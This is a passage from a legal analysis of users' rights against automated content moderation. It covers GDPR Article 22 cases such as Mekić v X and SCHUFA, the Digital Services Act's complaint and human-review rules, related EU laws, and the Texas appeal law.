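Kate Klonick's *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) is a sharp reply to Douek, who associates Klonick's research with the courtroom view of moderation. Klonick concedes that appeals often come too late and offer too little. But she denies that anyone has to choose between appeals and systemic reform, since appeals are part of the system, and she worries that Douek's framing could undo protections that advocates fought to win. She also doubts that plans and audits would escape the charge of being theatre, citing Ethan Bernstein's finding that closer observation can lead factory workers to hide what they do. And she objects to having a government agency enforce the reforms, because the agency would gain influence over the least visible parts of speech regulation, a risk that a user's appeal to a platform does not carry.

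The EFF has continued to defend individual users while accepting that automation will stay. Early in the pandemic, York and McSherry (2020) argued that *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable*. In July 2026 they no longer expected automation to be temporary, and argued that accountability must keep pace with it. They open their recommendations with a statistic about errors by Meta's terrorist-content detection software, taken from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. Politico had reported in 2021 that, according to such documents, the software wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77 percent of the time. No user could have worked out that error rate from the removal of her own post, but a user who knew it would still have needed an appeal to get her post back. In October, McSherry (2026) granted in *Social Media When Elections Are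 Close* that perfect moderation with swift appeals is impossible at scale, but insisted that powerful platforms must try to come reasonably close.

A platform could also use appeals to find the faults behind wrongful removals. When the woman who filmed her street wins, it could check which entry caused the removal and restore every other copy, so that the 9,800 people who never appealed benefit from the 200 who did. The Oversight Board does something similar when it decides a single case and then recommends wider changes. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that Meta has implemented 75 percent of its more than 300 recommendations. This suggests that individual cases can change a system, although the figure doesn't show how many mistakes the changes prevented. The Board also hears only a tiny share of the cases users bring.

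## The legal right not to be judged by a machine alone

European lawmakers gave people a right against machine decisions decades before platforms began to moderate speech with software. The right is part of data protection law, which governs what organisations do with information about people. Its current version, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts solely automated decisions with serious consequences. It applies to content moderation because a post linked to a user's account is normally information about that user, but it covers only a small part of moderation. Lawmakers mostly gave reasons other than dignity for the right, though it resembles the dignity objection in that a user can rely on it without showing that the decision was wrong.

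### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan to link public files on citizens through a single identification number. The outcry led to a data protection law in January 1978. Its first article prohibited computing from harming human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. Its second barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision.

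The phrase "human identity" was the closest these provisions came to mentioning dignity. They fit some moderation decisions better than others. A company would have broken the rule if it closed an account only because software had profiled the owner as a likely fraudster. It probably would not have done so by using software to judge a single comment, because reading one comment doesn't define the commenter's personality.

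The European Commission proposed a similar rule for the whole European Community in 1990, and it became Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. It covered decisions that significantly affected a person and rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things like his creditworthiness or conduct. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, calls it a "qualified right" because a statute or a contract could permit such decisions. A contract could do so only if the company granted the person's request or otherwise protected his interests, for instance by letting him give his point of view.

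FIDIS, a European research network on digital identity, quotes the Commission's reasons. One was that large institutions held extensive profiles of people, and a person judged solely on his "data shadow" would lose "the capacity to influence decision-making processes". Another was that a computer's results look objective, so a human decision-maker may give them too much weight and abdicate his responsibility.

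Neither passage mentions dignity, but many legal scholars have since described the rule as protecting it. That is reasonable if dignity includes having a say in decisions about your own life. The worry about influence resembles Mashaw's argument for being heard, and the worry about deference to machines is an early description of automation bias.

For years the rule had little visible effect. FIDIS looked for case law on Article 15 and found none. The EU replaced that article with Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, and other countries, including Brazil, adopted their own rules on automated decisions. The GDPR's official explanation of Article 22 mentions errors and discrimination but again not dignity. Its examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention, so the drafters apparently did not have speech in mind.

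### What Article 22 requires

Article 22 applies when there is a decision about a person, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on that person or affects them in a "similarly significant" way. If any of these conditions is not met, Article 22 does not prevent the platform from using automation.

If all these conditions hold, the platform may automate the decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or he has explicitly consented. A platform that relies on contract or consent must at least let him obtain human intervention, express his point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must contain suitable safeguards.

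These exceptions fit badly with the strictest dignity arguments. Someone who believes that machine judgment turns a person into an object won't accept that a statute or a platform's terms of service can excuse it. The exceptions make more sense if the aim is to preserve people's influence over decisions about them, because someone who can make a human reconsider regains some of that influence.

The EU Court of Justice clarified what counts as a "decision" in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score and received only general information. SCHUFA argued that it had only provided a number and that the lender had made the decision.

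The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If SCHUFA had been right, the woman would have had nobody to turn to, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA would officially have decided nothing. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never object.

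A platform that buys threat scores from an outside company and nearly always follows them is in much the same position as that lender. It is less clear what *SCHUFA* means for a platform that runs its own LLM and has its own moderators click "confirm". That platform can explain both steps, so the gap that worried the court doesn't arise, but the moderators may still draw strongly on the LLM's answer.

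### Danny Mekić against X

The best-known application of Article 22 to speech began on 11 October 2023, when Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and PhD student, posted on X (formerly Twitter). He quoted a critic of an EU plan who objected that authorities would scan the chats of hundreds of millions of people to catch a relatively small number of criminals. He also linked to a news article whose headline contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's detection software flagged the post as a possible breach of its rules against child abuse, and X hid his account and posts from search results. Hiding or restricting a user without telling him is often called shadowbanning.

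Mekić learned of the restriction only because other users told him they couldn't find him. On 13 October he asked X for the data it held about him and about the restriction. Three days later X reviewed the case again, concluded that the restriction was unjustified and lifted it, but didn't tell him that either. In November it answered his request by pointing to parts of its privacy policy. He went to court, and X first identified the post in a letter in January 2024.

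X argued that the decision was not automated, because people had set the parameters of the detection system. The Amsterdam District Court rejected this argument on 4 July 2024 because no person had taken part in the decision to restrict Mekić's account (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). Under this ruling, setting the parameters does not count as taking part in each decision the system makes, though the people who set them may well be answerable for the system.

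The court also found the effect significant. Mekić used his account to promote himself professionally, so being harder to find affected his work. The court added that if X had reported him to NCMEC, an American organisation that fights child abuse, he might have faced a criminal complaint and been unable to enter the United States. Considering this was generous to Mekić, since the same ruling found too little evidence that X had made such a report, but the usual legal test includes a decision's potential effects.

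Mekić won information rather than a right to human review. The court accepted that X has a responsibility to protect its platform, and it didn't fault X for restricting the account while X investigated. But it held that X should have told him about the restriction when imposing it, so that he could object. The court ordered X to explain the automated decision, including the factors behind it, and to hand over his reputation scores, the labels on his account and his records in Guano, an internal system that logs every action X takes on an account. X had a month to comply, after which it would owe €4,000 a day. The next day the same court ruled against X under the Digital Services Act and awarded damages. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, believed this was the first award of damages under that law.

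X offered Mekić some of the information if he signed a confidentiality agreement, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*. He refused, and X then asked the court to lift or reduce the penalties. The court declined because X could have complied but chose not to.

X also appealed against the original order, and on 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled mostly for Mekić. By then the dispute was about how much of the Guano records X could black out as trade secrets. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the judges read the full records and considered X's objections section by section. They let X withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, which might help people who run bots, but found that X had offered only general fears as grounds for withholding most of the rest.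 In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, van Bruggen (2026), the Dutch state secretary for justice, told parliament that the ruling was enforceable at once and did not reinterpret the right of access.

The restriction had lasted five days, and the litigation over its records took about two and a half years. Mekić represented himself at first, but he was researching automated decisions for his PhD, and few other users would have known what to ask for.

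### When a human's involvement is meaningful

A platform could try to avoid Article 22 by having someone approve whatever the software proposes. European data protection regulators anticipated this in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. Rechtbank Amsterdam applied nearly the same test to X.

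In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that token human review was not enough in a case about Uber closing drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that the team's role was much more than symbolic. For instance, Uber had not explained what qualifications its reviewers had.

The moderator who must click "confirm" before the lasagne post comes down meets the regulators' test if she has the information, time and freedom to disagree. The decision is still solely automated if she sees only a score of 0.80, or if her employer doesn't let her overrule the software. How often she agrees with the software isn't enough to show whether she meets the test, because a careful reviewer would also agree with an accurate system nearly all the time.

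Users like Ault can't see any of this from outside, so the burden of proof matters. In a Belgian case against Meta, the Ghent Court of Appeal put it on the company. With one exception, Meta failed to show that a person had taken part in its sanctions against a politician, and the court treated those sanctions as automated.

The timing of human review also matters. Someone who reviews the lasagne post before it comes down, which Baum and Laux call a constitutive role, can take the decision outside Article 22. Someone who hears the appeal afterwards, a corrective role, can't do this because the software's decision has already taken effect. But she provides the human intervention that Article 22 requires when a platform relies on contract or consent, so she can help make the automated decision lawful.

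Hash matching is a harder case. The guidance *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?* from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies the British version of Article 22 to moderation. Under this guidance, a system that removes everything above a certain confidence score makes solely automated decisions. A tool that blocks links on a list of known child abuse pages does not, because people have already decided that those pages contain such material. The ICO roughly limits this reasoning to exact matches. Tools that also recognise altered copies of a picture, as platforms' hashes for abuse images generally do, are more likely to count as making solely automated decisions.

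This is consistent with the Amsterdam ruling. Unlike someone who sets a threshold without having seen the post, a person who adds a web address to a list has looked at that page. The ICO's distinction works less well when a post's meaning depends on who is posting, as with the journalist who reposts a propaganda video.

### Which moderation decisions are serious enough

For most removals, the question of human involvement doesn't arise, because they don't affect the user seriously enough. Rechtbank Amsterdam summarises the regulators' test as whether the effects are great or important enough to deserve attention. A decision can meet this test if it could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, if it has a lasting effect, or, in the extreme case, if it leads to exclusion or discrimination.

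In the Belgian case, Meta deleted several of the politician's Facebook posts, put warnings on his page and reduced the page's reach in 2021. Stolle (2024), in *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META*, reports that the Ghent court considered only the reduced reach significant enough for Article 22. A politician depends on spreading messages, and the shadowban affected every message he posted, while each deletion affected only one. The court awarded him the cost of advertising to his own followers during 2021 and damages for harm to his reputation.

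The court still found the deletions unlawful, even those that Facebook's rules justified, because Meta had not properly told users about its automated decisions. This reasoning is hard to follow, because the duty to inform that the court relied on refers to decisions covered by Article 22, and the court had just held that Article 22 did not cover the deletions. The court also said that its judgment would not automatically apply to other disputes over Facebook's rules.

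A single deletion can significantly affect some users. In the ICO's example, software removes a video by someone who earns most of their income from videos, and the lost revenue brings the removal under Article 22. The ICO thinks that whether a decision has a significant effect depends on the person, the service and how the person uses it, so it expects platforms to be able to identify which of their automated decisions have such effects. This is feasible for accounts that receive advertising money from the platform, but much harder for people who find customers through ordinary posts.

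On this approach, two people could post the same video and lose it for the same reason, but only the one who makes a living from it would have a right to human review. Article 22 would probably not help the woman whose comments about her town's flood defences disappear during the debate, and it would almost certainly not help the man in the parking dispute. The test measures harm to a person's circumstances, and it poorly measures what people lose when they can't speak at the right moment.

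Account disablement is a much better candidate. Camille Hanson, whose business depended on the accounts she lost, resembles the creator in the ICO's example. Ault lives in Canada and so probably couldn't use the GDPR, but a European who lost 20 years of photographs and contacts could argue that permanent closure is both lasting and a form of exclusion. That argument seems strong, but the Dutch and Belgian courts relied on professional and political harm. Someone who used the account only to keep in touch with friends would be asking a court to go further than they did.

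### What the user gets

When a moderation decision is serious enough for this right to apply, the platform usually relies on the exception for contracts, since users agree to its rules when they sign up. The ICO accepts that this may work. The automation needn't be absolutely essential to the contract, but it has to be more than just useful. The ICO doubts that explicit consent could work, because users are unlikely to give it freely.

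The Ghent court also accepted that Meta might automate enforcement to perform its contract. Meta lost on this point because no human had intervened and the politician had no way to contest the shadowban. In practice, Article 22 leaves platforms considerable freedom to let software act first, but for serious decisions it requires a real chance to get a human to reconsider. This right is much narrower than the right to appeal under the Digital Services Act, which doesn't depend on how badly the decision affects the user.

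A user also needs to know what to contest. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, a credit case from February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that a person is entitled to an explanation of the automated procedure and of its result in her own case. Three Amsterdam researchers, Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025), applied the ruling to X in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, an expert opinion for Mekić's appeal. They conclude that a platform can't describe its algorithm only in general terms and that a non-expert must be able to understand its answer. The platform doesn't have to hand over the mathematical formula. They write that if X says only that an account broke the rules at some point for some reason, the user has nothing to argue against. Meta's one-line explanation to Ault would fail that standard.

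### Changes in Britain and the EU

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, and its new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. For most personal data, a platform no longer needs a contract, consent or a statute to let software alone make a significant decision. It must still tell the user about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and provide human intervention. The law has moved from restricting automated decisions to requiring safeguards around them, which is how Article 22 already worked for most moderation.

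The older restrictions still apply to significant decisions that rely even partly on sensitive data, such as a person's political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. This could matter a great deal for speech, because people reveal these things when they argue about politics or faith. But it is uncertain whether software that removes an insult from a political post has relied on the writer's political opinions or only on the insult.

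The Act also puts the test of meaningful human involvement into statute. Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. A future government could therefore, without a new Act, make it easier or harder for a quick confirmation to count as human judgment. The ICO has put its moderation guidance under review because of the Act, but the examples in the guidance should remain useful for now, since the new rules still depend on meaningful involvement and similarly significant effects.

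The European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would specify when companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would keep the three exceptions, but a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

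For platforms, the change to the contract exception would matter most for account closures. A platform can already argue that nobody could read millions of posts before removing them. That argument is harder to make about closing established accounts, because far fewer people lose one, but under the proposal the platform wouldn't need to make it. Users would still have the right to human intervention afterwards.

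The member states' governments were less keen. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, revised the Commission's proposal. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) described as welcome a Council draft that appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22's structure. That draft was a negotiating position, and Article 22 will change only if the Council and the European Parliament agree on the same wording.

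## Appeals and human review in European platform law

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people in the EU a right to appeal content moderation decisions, no matter how little a decision harms them. It also requires some human involvement in deciding these appeals, but lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a person has to look at each one.

Suppose the woman who posted the burnt lasagne lives in Lisbon. An LLM at Facebook misclassifies her caption, "I am going to kill my husband", as a threat and removes the post without anyone at the company seeing it. The *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2022) sets out what Facebook must tell her, how she can respond and where she can go if Facebook doesn't reverse the decision. These rules have applied to platforms since February 2024, although small companies, roughly those with fewer than 50 staff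 and at most €10 million in annual turnover, are exempt from the rules on complaints and dispute settlement.

### What the notice must contain

Under Article 17, Facebook must send her a statement of reasons by the day it removes the post. In it, Facebook must identify the rule it thinks she broke, explain why the post breaks it, give the facts it relied on and tell her how to challenge the decision. It must also tell her whether it used software to find the post or to make the decision. The same duty applies when a platform demotes a post, cuts off payments or closes an account, so it normally rules out silent restrictions like the one X placed on Danny Mekić.

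The reasons must be specific enough for a user to appeal effectively. The notice Jasmine Ault received in Canada almost certainly was not that specific.

Platforms don't have to give a statement of reasons when they restrict "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which mostly means spam. A person whom the software wrongly flags as a spammer is still entitled to one, but won't receive it if the platform relies on the flag.

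The DSA's duty to disclose automation covers only the original decision. When Facebook answers a user's appeal, it must give reasons and mention other remedies, but the DSA doesn't expressly require it to say whether software decided the appeal. The user could learn that an LLM removed her post without ever finding out whether an LLM also rejected her appeal.

### The complaint to the platform

The DSA calls an internal appeal a complaint. Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Internal complaint-handling system*, gives users at least six months to file one electronically and free of charge. The six months start when the platform informs the user of its decision, so the deadline can't pass while a platform hides a post without telling the user.

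People who report posts can complain too. If the neighbour in the parking dispute reports the vermin comment and the platform leaves it up, she has the same right to complain as the man would have if the platform removed it. Douek worries that appeals mostly help people who post. Since the DSA gives both sides the right to complain, that would be because posters use the system more.

The platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds to think that the post broke neither the law nor the platform's rules, or if the complaint shows that the user's conduct doesn't warrant the measure. A user who admits breaking a rule can therefore still argue that losing a 20-year-old account is too harsh a penalty. This is about as close as the DSA comes to the mercy that Henderson and Brennan-Marquez want, although the user would be claiming fair treatment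 rather than asking for a favour.

Article 20 sets no deadline for answering complaints and only requires platforms to handle them in a "timely" and diligent way. After a warning, a platform must temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones. This should discourage some of the insincere appeals that concern Huq.

Article 12 requires platforms to offer users a means of communication that doesn't rely solely on automated tools, which is another thing Ault wanted. A European who could reach only a chatbot would therefore have grounds to object. But the person who replies needn't be able to reopen the user's case, so Article 12 doesn't guarantee human review.

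### The dispute settlement body

The woman in Lisbon can take the dispute to a certified dispute settlement body if Facebook rejects her complaint, or without complaining to Facebook first. A national regulator certifies each body for up to five years, after checking that it is independent of platforms and users, has the necessary expertise and doesn't pay its members according to who wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex disputes.

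She pays nothing or a nominal fee. If she wins, Facebook pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she doesn't have to cover Facebook's costs unless she clearly acted in bad faith.

This makes the process cheap for users, but it gives the bodies mixed incentives, because users choose the body and platforms provide most of its income. A body might favour users to attract more cases, or it might try not to annoy the platforms that fund it. Certification reduces these temptations but can't remove them. Appeals Centre Europe, which the Irish regulator certified, started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, which Meta funded. The grant doesn't show that its decisions favour Meta, but a user whose account Meta has removed might reasonably ask about it.

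The outcome isn't binding. Facebook must engage with the body in good faith, but it can lose and still refuse to restore the post.

Article 21, which governs these bodies, contains no rule against automated decisions. However, Recital 59, part of the official explanation at the start of the DSA, requires independence at the level of "the natural persons in charge of resolving disputes". Lawmakers evidently expected people to decide these cases. That expectation is clearer here than anywhere else in the DSA, although platforms are free to ignore the decisions.

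### Regulators and courts

She can also complain to the Portuguese regulator, which would normally pass a complaint about Facebook to its Irish counterpart because Meta's European headquarters are in Ireland. Regulators can penalise a company for running a bad appeal system, but they don't decide whether a caption about lasagne is a threat. The European Commission can open its own cases against the largest platforms, and when it does, national regulators leave the matter to it.

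She can sue at any point without trying the other routes first, and a court can order Facebook to restore the post. She can also seek compensation for losses that a breach of the DSA caused her. In Mekić's DSA case, the Amsterdam court found that X had not given him proper reasons or an adequate point of contact.

National contract law sometimes protects users more than the DSA, which generally allows a platform to close an account before hearing from the user. In July 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Facebook's terms on removing posts and blocking accounts were invalid because they gave users too little chance to respond. Facebook had to commit to telling users about a removal at least afterwards and about a planned account block in advance, with reasons, an opportunity to reply and then a new decision. This is close to the hearing that Mashaw's theory calls for. The German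 rule is about whether the user gets an answer to her side of the story, so an LLM with the power to change the decision might satisfy it.

### Must a person look at each complaint?

Article 20(6) requires platforms to have suitably qualified people supervise decisions on complaints, and it forbids them to make those decisions "solely" by automated means. Under a case-by-case reading, a person must take part in deciding each complaint, while under a supervision reading, software may decide individual complaints as long as people supervise the complaint system.

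Suppose Facebook receives 10,000 complaints in Portuguese in one month. An LLM reads and decides each complaint and sends the user an explanation. Three well-trained reviewers then check a random sample of 500 decisions, reverse any that are wrong and have the model corrected. Facebook has complied with Article 20(6) on the supervision reading, but on the case-by-case reading it has broken the law in at least the 9,500 cases that no reviewer checked, even where the model decided correctly.

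Griffin and Stallman, writing for Verfassungsblog, defend the supervision reading. They emphasise that staff must supervise the decisions, which seems to allow a more high-level role than examining every complaint. They also rely on Recital 58, which calls for complaint systems that are easily accessible, lead to fair outcomes and "are subject to human review where automated means are used". They point out that the phrase "subject to human review" grammatically applies to the systems, not the complaints.

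The ban on deciding "solely" by automated means is harder to reconcile with their view. It applies to the decisions that platforms send to individual complainants. If the LLM rejects a complaint that isn't among the 500, that decision seems to rest on automated means alone. Facebook could answer that its staff designed and corrected the system. But the Amsterdam District Court rejected a very similar argument under the GDPR, when X argued that people had set the parameters of its detection software. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". It would be odd if almost the same words protected people much less in a law about appeals, where the user is often already contesting a machine's decision.

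The DSA's rules on reports of illegal content also support the case-by-case reading. Article 16 lets a platform use software to decide what to do about a report, as long as it tells the person who sent it. For complaints, lawmakers went further and restricted the automation itself.

Recital 58 supports Griffin and Stallman less than it first appears to. EU courts use recitals to interpret an article but don't let a recital override it. The phrase "where automated means are used" could also refer to each decision in which a platform used software.

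The drafting history is ambiguous. The Commission's 2020 proposal prohibited platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means but did not mention supervision. The text that the European Parliament (2022) adopted in July 2022 added a requirement that qualified staff supervise these decisions. Supervision seems more naturally read as an additional safeguard, because lawmakers kept the original words and joined the new ones to them with "and". But the addition could also be read as explaining how much human involvement the original words required.

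The case-by-case reading therefore fits the article better, though it might not require much. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on a complaint, with the LLM's draft answer in front of her, has arguably supervised the decision and kept it from being solely automated. A court could borrow the GDPR test and ask whether she had the authority, competence and information to disagree. Without a test like this, the case-by-case reading would give users only the quick glance that Griffin and Stallman think is worthless.

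It would also delay some users whose complaints are justified. Article 20(6) covers decisions in the user's favour as well as refusals, so even if an LLM recognised the lasagne joke within seconds, Facebook would have to wait for a person before upholding the complaint. Facebook could probably avoid the delay by correcting its mistake before formally deciding the complaint. A clearer law would let software grant complaints and require human review only for refusals.

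Only the EU Court of Justice can settle what Article 20(6) means for the whole EU. But the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and an auditor who checks their complaint systems has to take some view of what the paragraph requires. A lot of money depends on the answer, because the case-by-case reading would require Meta to have enough reviewers for every complaint in every language, while the supervision reading would let it use LLMs to decide European complaints with a small expert team behind them.

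### Copyright and terrorist content

Other EU laws use different wording for the human's role. Article 17(9) of the 2019 Copyright Directive applies to platforms such as YouTube, which compare uploads with files that copyright owners supply. If a filter blocks a user's video, the user can complain, and the platform's decision to block or remove it "shall be subject to human review".

This directive requires human review of the decision itself. The comparison gives the supervision reading some support, because a defender could argue that lawmakers knew how to demand human review of decisions and chose weaker wording for the DSA three years later. But Article 20(6) of the DSA also applies to decisions, and only the recital refers to systems. The comparison is not enough to overcome the ban on solely automated decisions.

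Member states had to write the directive into their own laws, and Germany did so precisely. Its 2021 act on copyright and platforms requires impartial natural persons to decide complaints within a week, so a platform cannot let an LLM decide while staff check samples.

Requiring human review makes sense in copyright because the exceptions depend on context. A filter can recognise eight seconds of a film, but somebody still has to judge whether a reviewer quoted them to criticise the acting. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice upheld Article 17 of the directive against a challenge by Poland, partly because of its safeguards for users. The court warned that a filter that couldn't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression. Better models could help filters meet that test more often, but human review would still be a separate requirement.

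The 2024 Platform Work Directive is even more direct. It protects people who work through platforms, such as delivery riders, and requires a human to make any decision to close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The rule probably wouldn't cover someone like Camille Hanson, who lost her income when Meta closed her accounts, because she used Meta's platforms to find customers and didn't get her work assigned through them.

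The 2021 regulation on terrorist content calls for human oversight before the appeal stage. Authorities can order a platform to remove terrorist content within an hour, and can require a platform exposed to such content to take further measures of its own. If those measures involve technical tools, the platform must provide safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", so that it doesn't remove other material by mistake.

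A user whose post is removed because of such measures can complain. The platform must examine every complaint, restore wrongly removed material without undue delay and tell the user the outcome within two weeks. It must also keep removed material for six months so that it can be restored. These guarantees are firmer than the DSA's requirement of a "timely" answer, but the complaints article doesn't expressly require a person to decide.

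The regulation gives accuracy as the reason for human verification. This reason fits the case of a journalist who reposts a propaganda video to report on it. The regulation exempts journalism, but the exemption helps her only if a person or software recognises her post as journalism. If a person checked the filter's results before removal, she might not need to complain at all, which would be better for her than a sympathetic hearing two weeks later.

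### The case against Meta's appeal form

Enforcement of the DSA's appeal rules has so far concerned more basic problems than who decides appeals. The Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). In October 2025 it announced preliminary findings, including that Facebook and Instagram didn't allow users to challenge moderation decisions effectively (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

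The problem was that the form didn't let users explain why they were appealing or provide evidence, as EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) describes. Yet Article 20(3) requires a system that helps people submit precise and substantiated complaints. The woman in Lisbon could have told Facebook that she disagreed, but not that the caption was a joke about dinner, so a human reviewer would have had to judge from the post alone.

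On 30 November 2026, the Commission accepted Meta's promises to change this and made them legally binding. According to EUbusiness, Meta will let users explain their complaint in a new text box and attach up to three files. Meta has four months to make the changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, which puts the deadline almost three years after the Commission opened the case. Meta avoids a fine for these problems, but it could be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover if it breaks a commitment.

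The attachments should help most with disputes about accounts. A woman whose business page Meta has closed could send proof that the page is hers, which even a skilled reviewer couldn't learn from reading posts. But the commitments EUbusiness lists don't include human review, so an LLM might be the only reader of what users write in the new text box.

Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors online censorship, wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and what role automation will play. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the organisation documented more than 700 cases across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. Dimitratou says account holders describe their attempts to get redress under the DSA as largely unsuccessful. Her figures show that hundreds of people thought the existing procedure had failed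 them, but not how often appeals fail, because people who quickly got their accounts back had little reason to contact her.

The Commission told Ströbele Romero's outlet, netzpolitik.org, that closing the case was not a finding that Meta complied with all the rules on reporting content. The settlement therefore leaves open whether Meta may let LLMs decide complaints. The Commission can open new cases, but it currently has none on Meta's content moderation or complaint procedures. Other parts of its investigation continue, including those on deceptive advertising and the visibility of political posts.

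### The Irish investigation into X

On 12 November 2025, Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), opened a formal investigation into X's complaint system. It is examining whether people who report a post for breaking X's own rules can appeal if X leaves it up, whether X properly informs people of the outcome of their reports and their right to appeal, and whether the complaint system is easy to find and use. The regulator had information from its own supervision of X, the NGO HateAid, and a user's complaint. It can fine a company up to 6 percent of turnover or agree on binding changes with it.

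This investigation matters more for the neighbour in the parking dispute than for the man who insulted her. Article 20(1) covers decisions that a platform takes "upon the receipt of a notice". Recital 58 supports reading this to cover reports that a post breaches X's rules, because it expressly includes people who report posts that violate a platform's terms. The phrase could also be read more narrowly, as covering only formal notices of illegal content, which would exclude people who report a breach of the rules.

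A dispute about whom the regulator could investigate soon halted the investigation. Elon Musk and X Holdings Corp argued that the regulator had no authority to investigate them because X's Irish company was the only provider of X in the EU. Ireland's High Court allowed them to bring a challenge in December 2025 and paused the investigation until it could hear the case, The Irish Times (2025) reported. The court rejected the challenge in November 2026 and lifted the pause, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*. The pause had lasted most of a year, and users still didn't have an answer about X's complaint system. Musk and X Holdings can raise the same issues again if the investigation goes against them.

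X's Irish company also went to court over how the regulator handled users' complaints about X's complaint system. The regulator had passed information from the complaints to the team that supervises platforms, and X asked the High Court to quash the decision to share it. In March 2026 the court refused to stop the regulator from using the information while the case continued (The Irish Times, *X refused stay in Coimisiún na Meán challenge*, 2026). X argued that the regulator was exceeding its powers, but The Irish Times reported in October 2026 that X had lost (*Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints*).

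That dispute has some bearing on Douek's argument, because a regulator can use individual complaints to spot a badly designed system only if whoever receives the complaints can pass them to those who supervise the platform.

### Accuracy, reasons and dignity

The DSA doesn't explain why complaint decisions need human involvement, so we have to infer the purpose from its rules, which most directly serve accuracy. Platforms must reverse decisions when a complaint gives them good grounds, and qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided. The largest platforms must also report how many people they assign to complaints in each EU language and what qualifications those people have. A reviewer who can't read Portuguese would be little use to the woman in Lisbon, though such a reviewer might satisfy someone who only wants a human in the process.

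The DSA also requires a platform to explain both the removal and its answer to the complaint. But a person doesn't have to write either explanation, so an LLM could write them.

The DSA mentions dignity in Article 34, which requires the largest platforms to assess how their services as a whole might harm fundamental rights. Its complaint rules don't mention dignity, but they protect users' chance to be heard, which is what Mashaw thought dignity required. They do less for users who want a person to answer for the decision. The largest platforms must have a compliance officer, but this officer reports to management and deals with regulators, and users have no right to question the officer.

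Users who want recognition from another person get the least from the law. Even on the case-by-case reading, the reviewer doesn't have to contact the user, give her own name or write any of the reply. If Facebook restores the lasagne post, the woman in Lisbon may never know whether anyone at the company understood the joke.

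## Appeal rights outside the European Union

Few laws outside the European Union require a person to decide an appeal about a removed post. In the United States, it is unsettled whether a legislature may require platforms to hear appeals at all, because platforms have their own free speech rights. India and Britain require appeal procedures but let platforms use software to decide individual cases. Brazil's right to review originally required a human reviewer, but Brazil later removed that requirement.

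### Texas and Florida

American users have no general legal right to appeal a platform's decision. In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws requiring large platforms to explain their decisions, as part of a campaign against what the states' Republican leaders saw as censorship of conservatives. NetChoice and CCIA, two trade associations whose members include Meta and Google, sued to block both laws.

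The Texas law, HB 20, applies to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. A platform that removes a post under its own rules must tell the user why, let them appeal and tell them the result. It has 14 days, not counting weekends, to review the post, according to NetChoice and CCIA's *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). A 2025 amendment also requires platforms to explain the complaint procedure in plain language. None of these duties requires a human reviewer, so an LLM could decide every appeal in Texas. The duties apply to removed posts, so they might not help someone like Jasmine Ault, who lost whole accounts.

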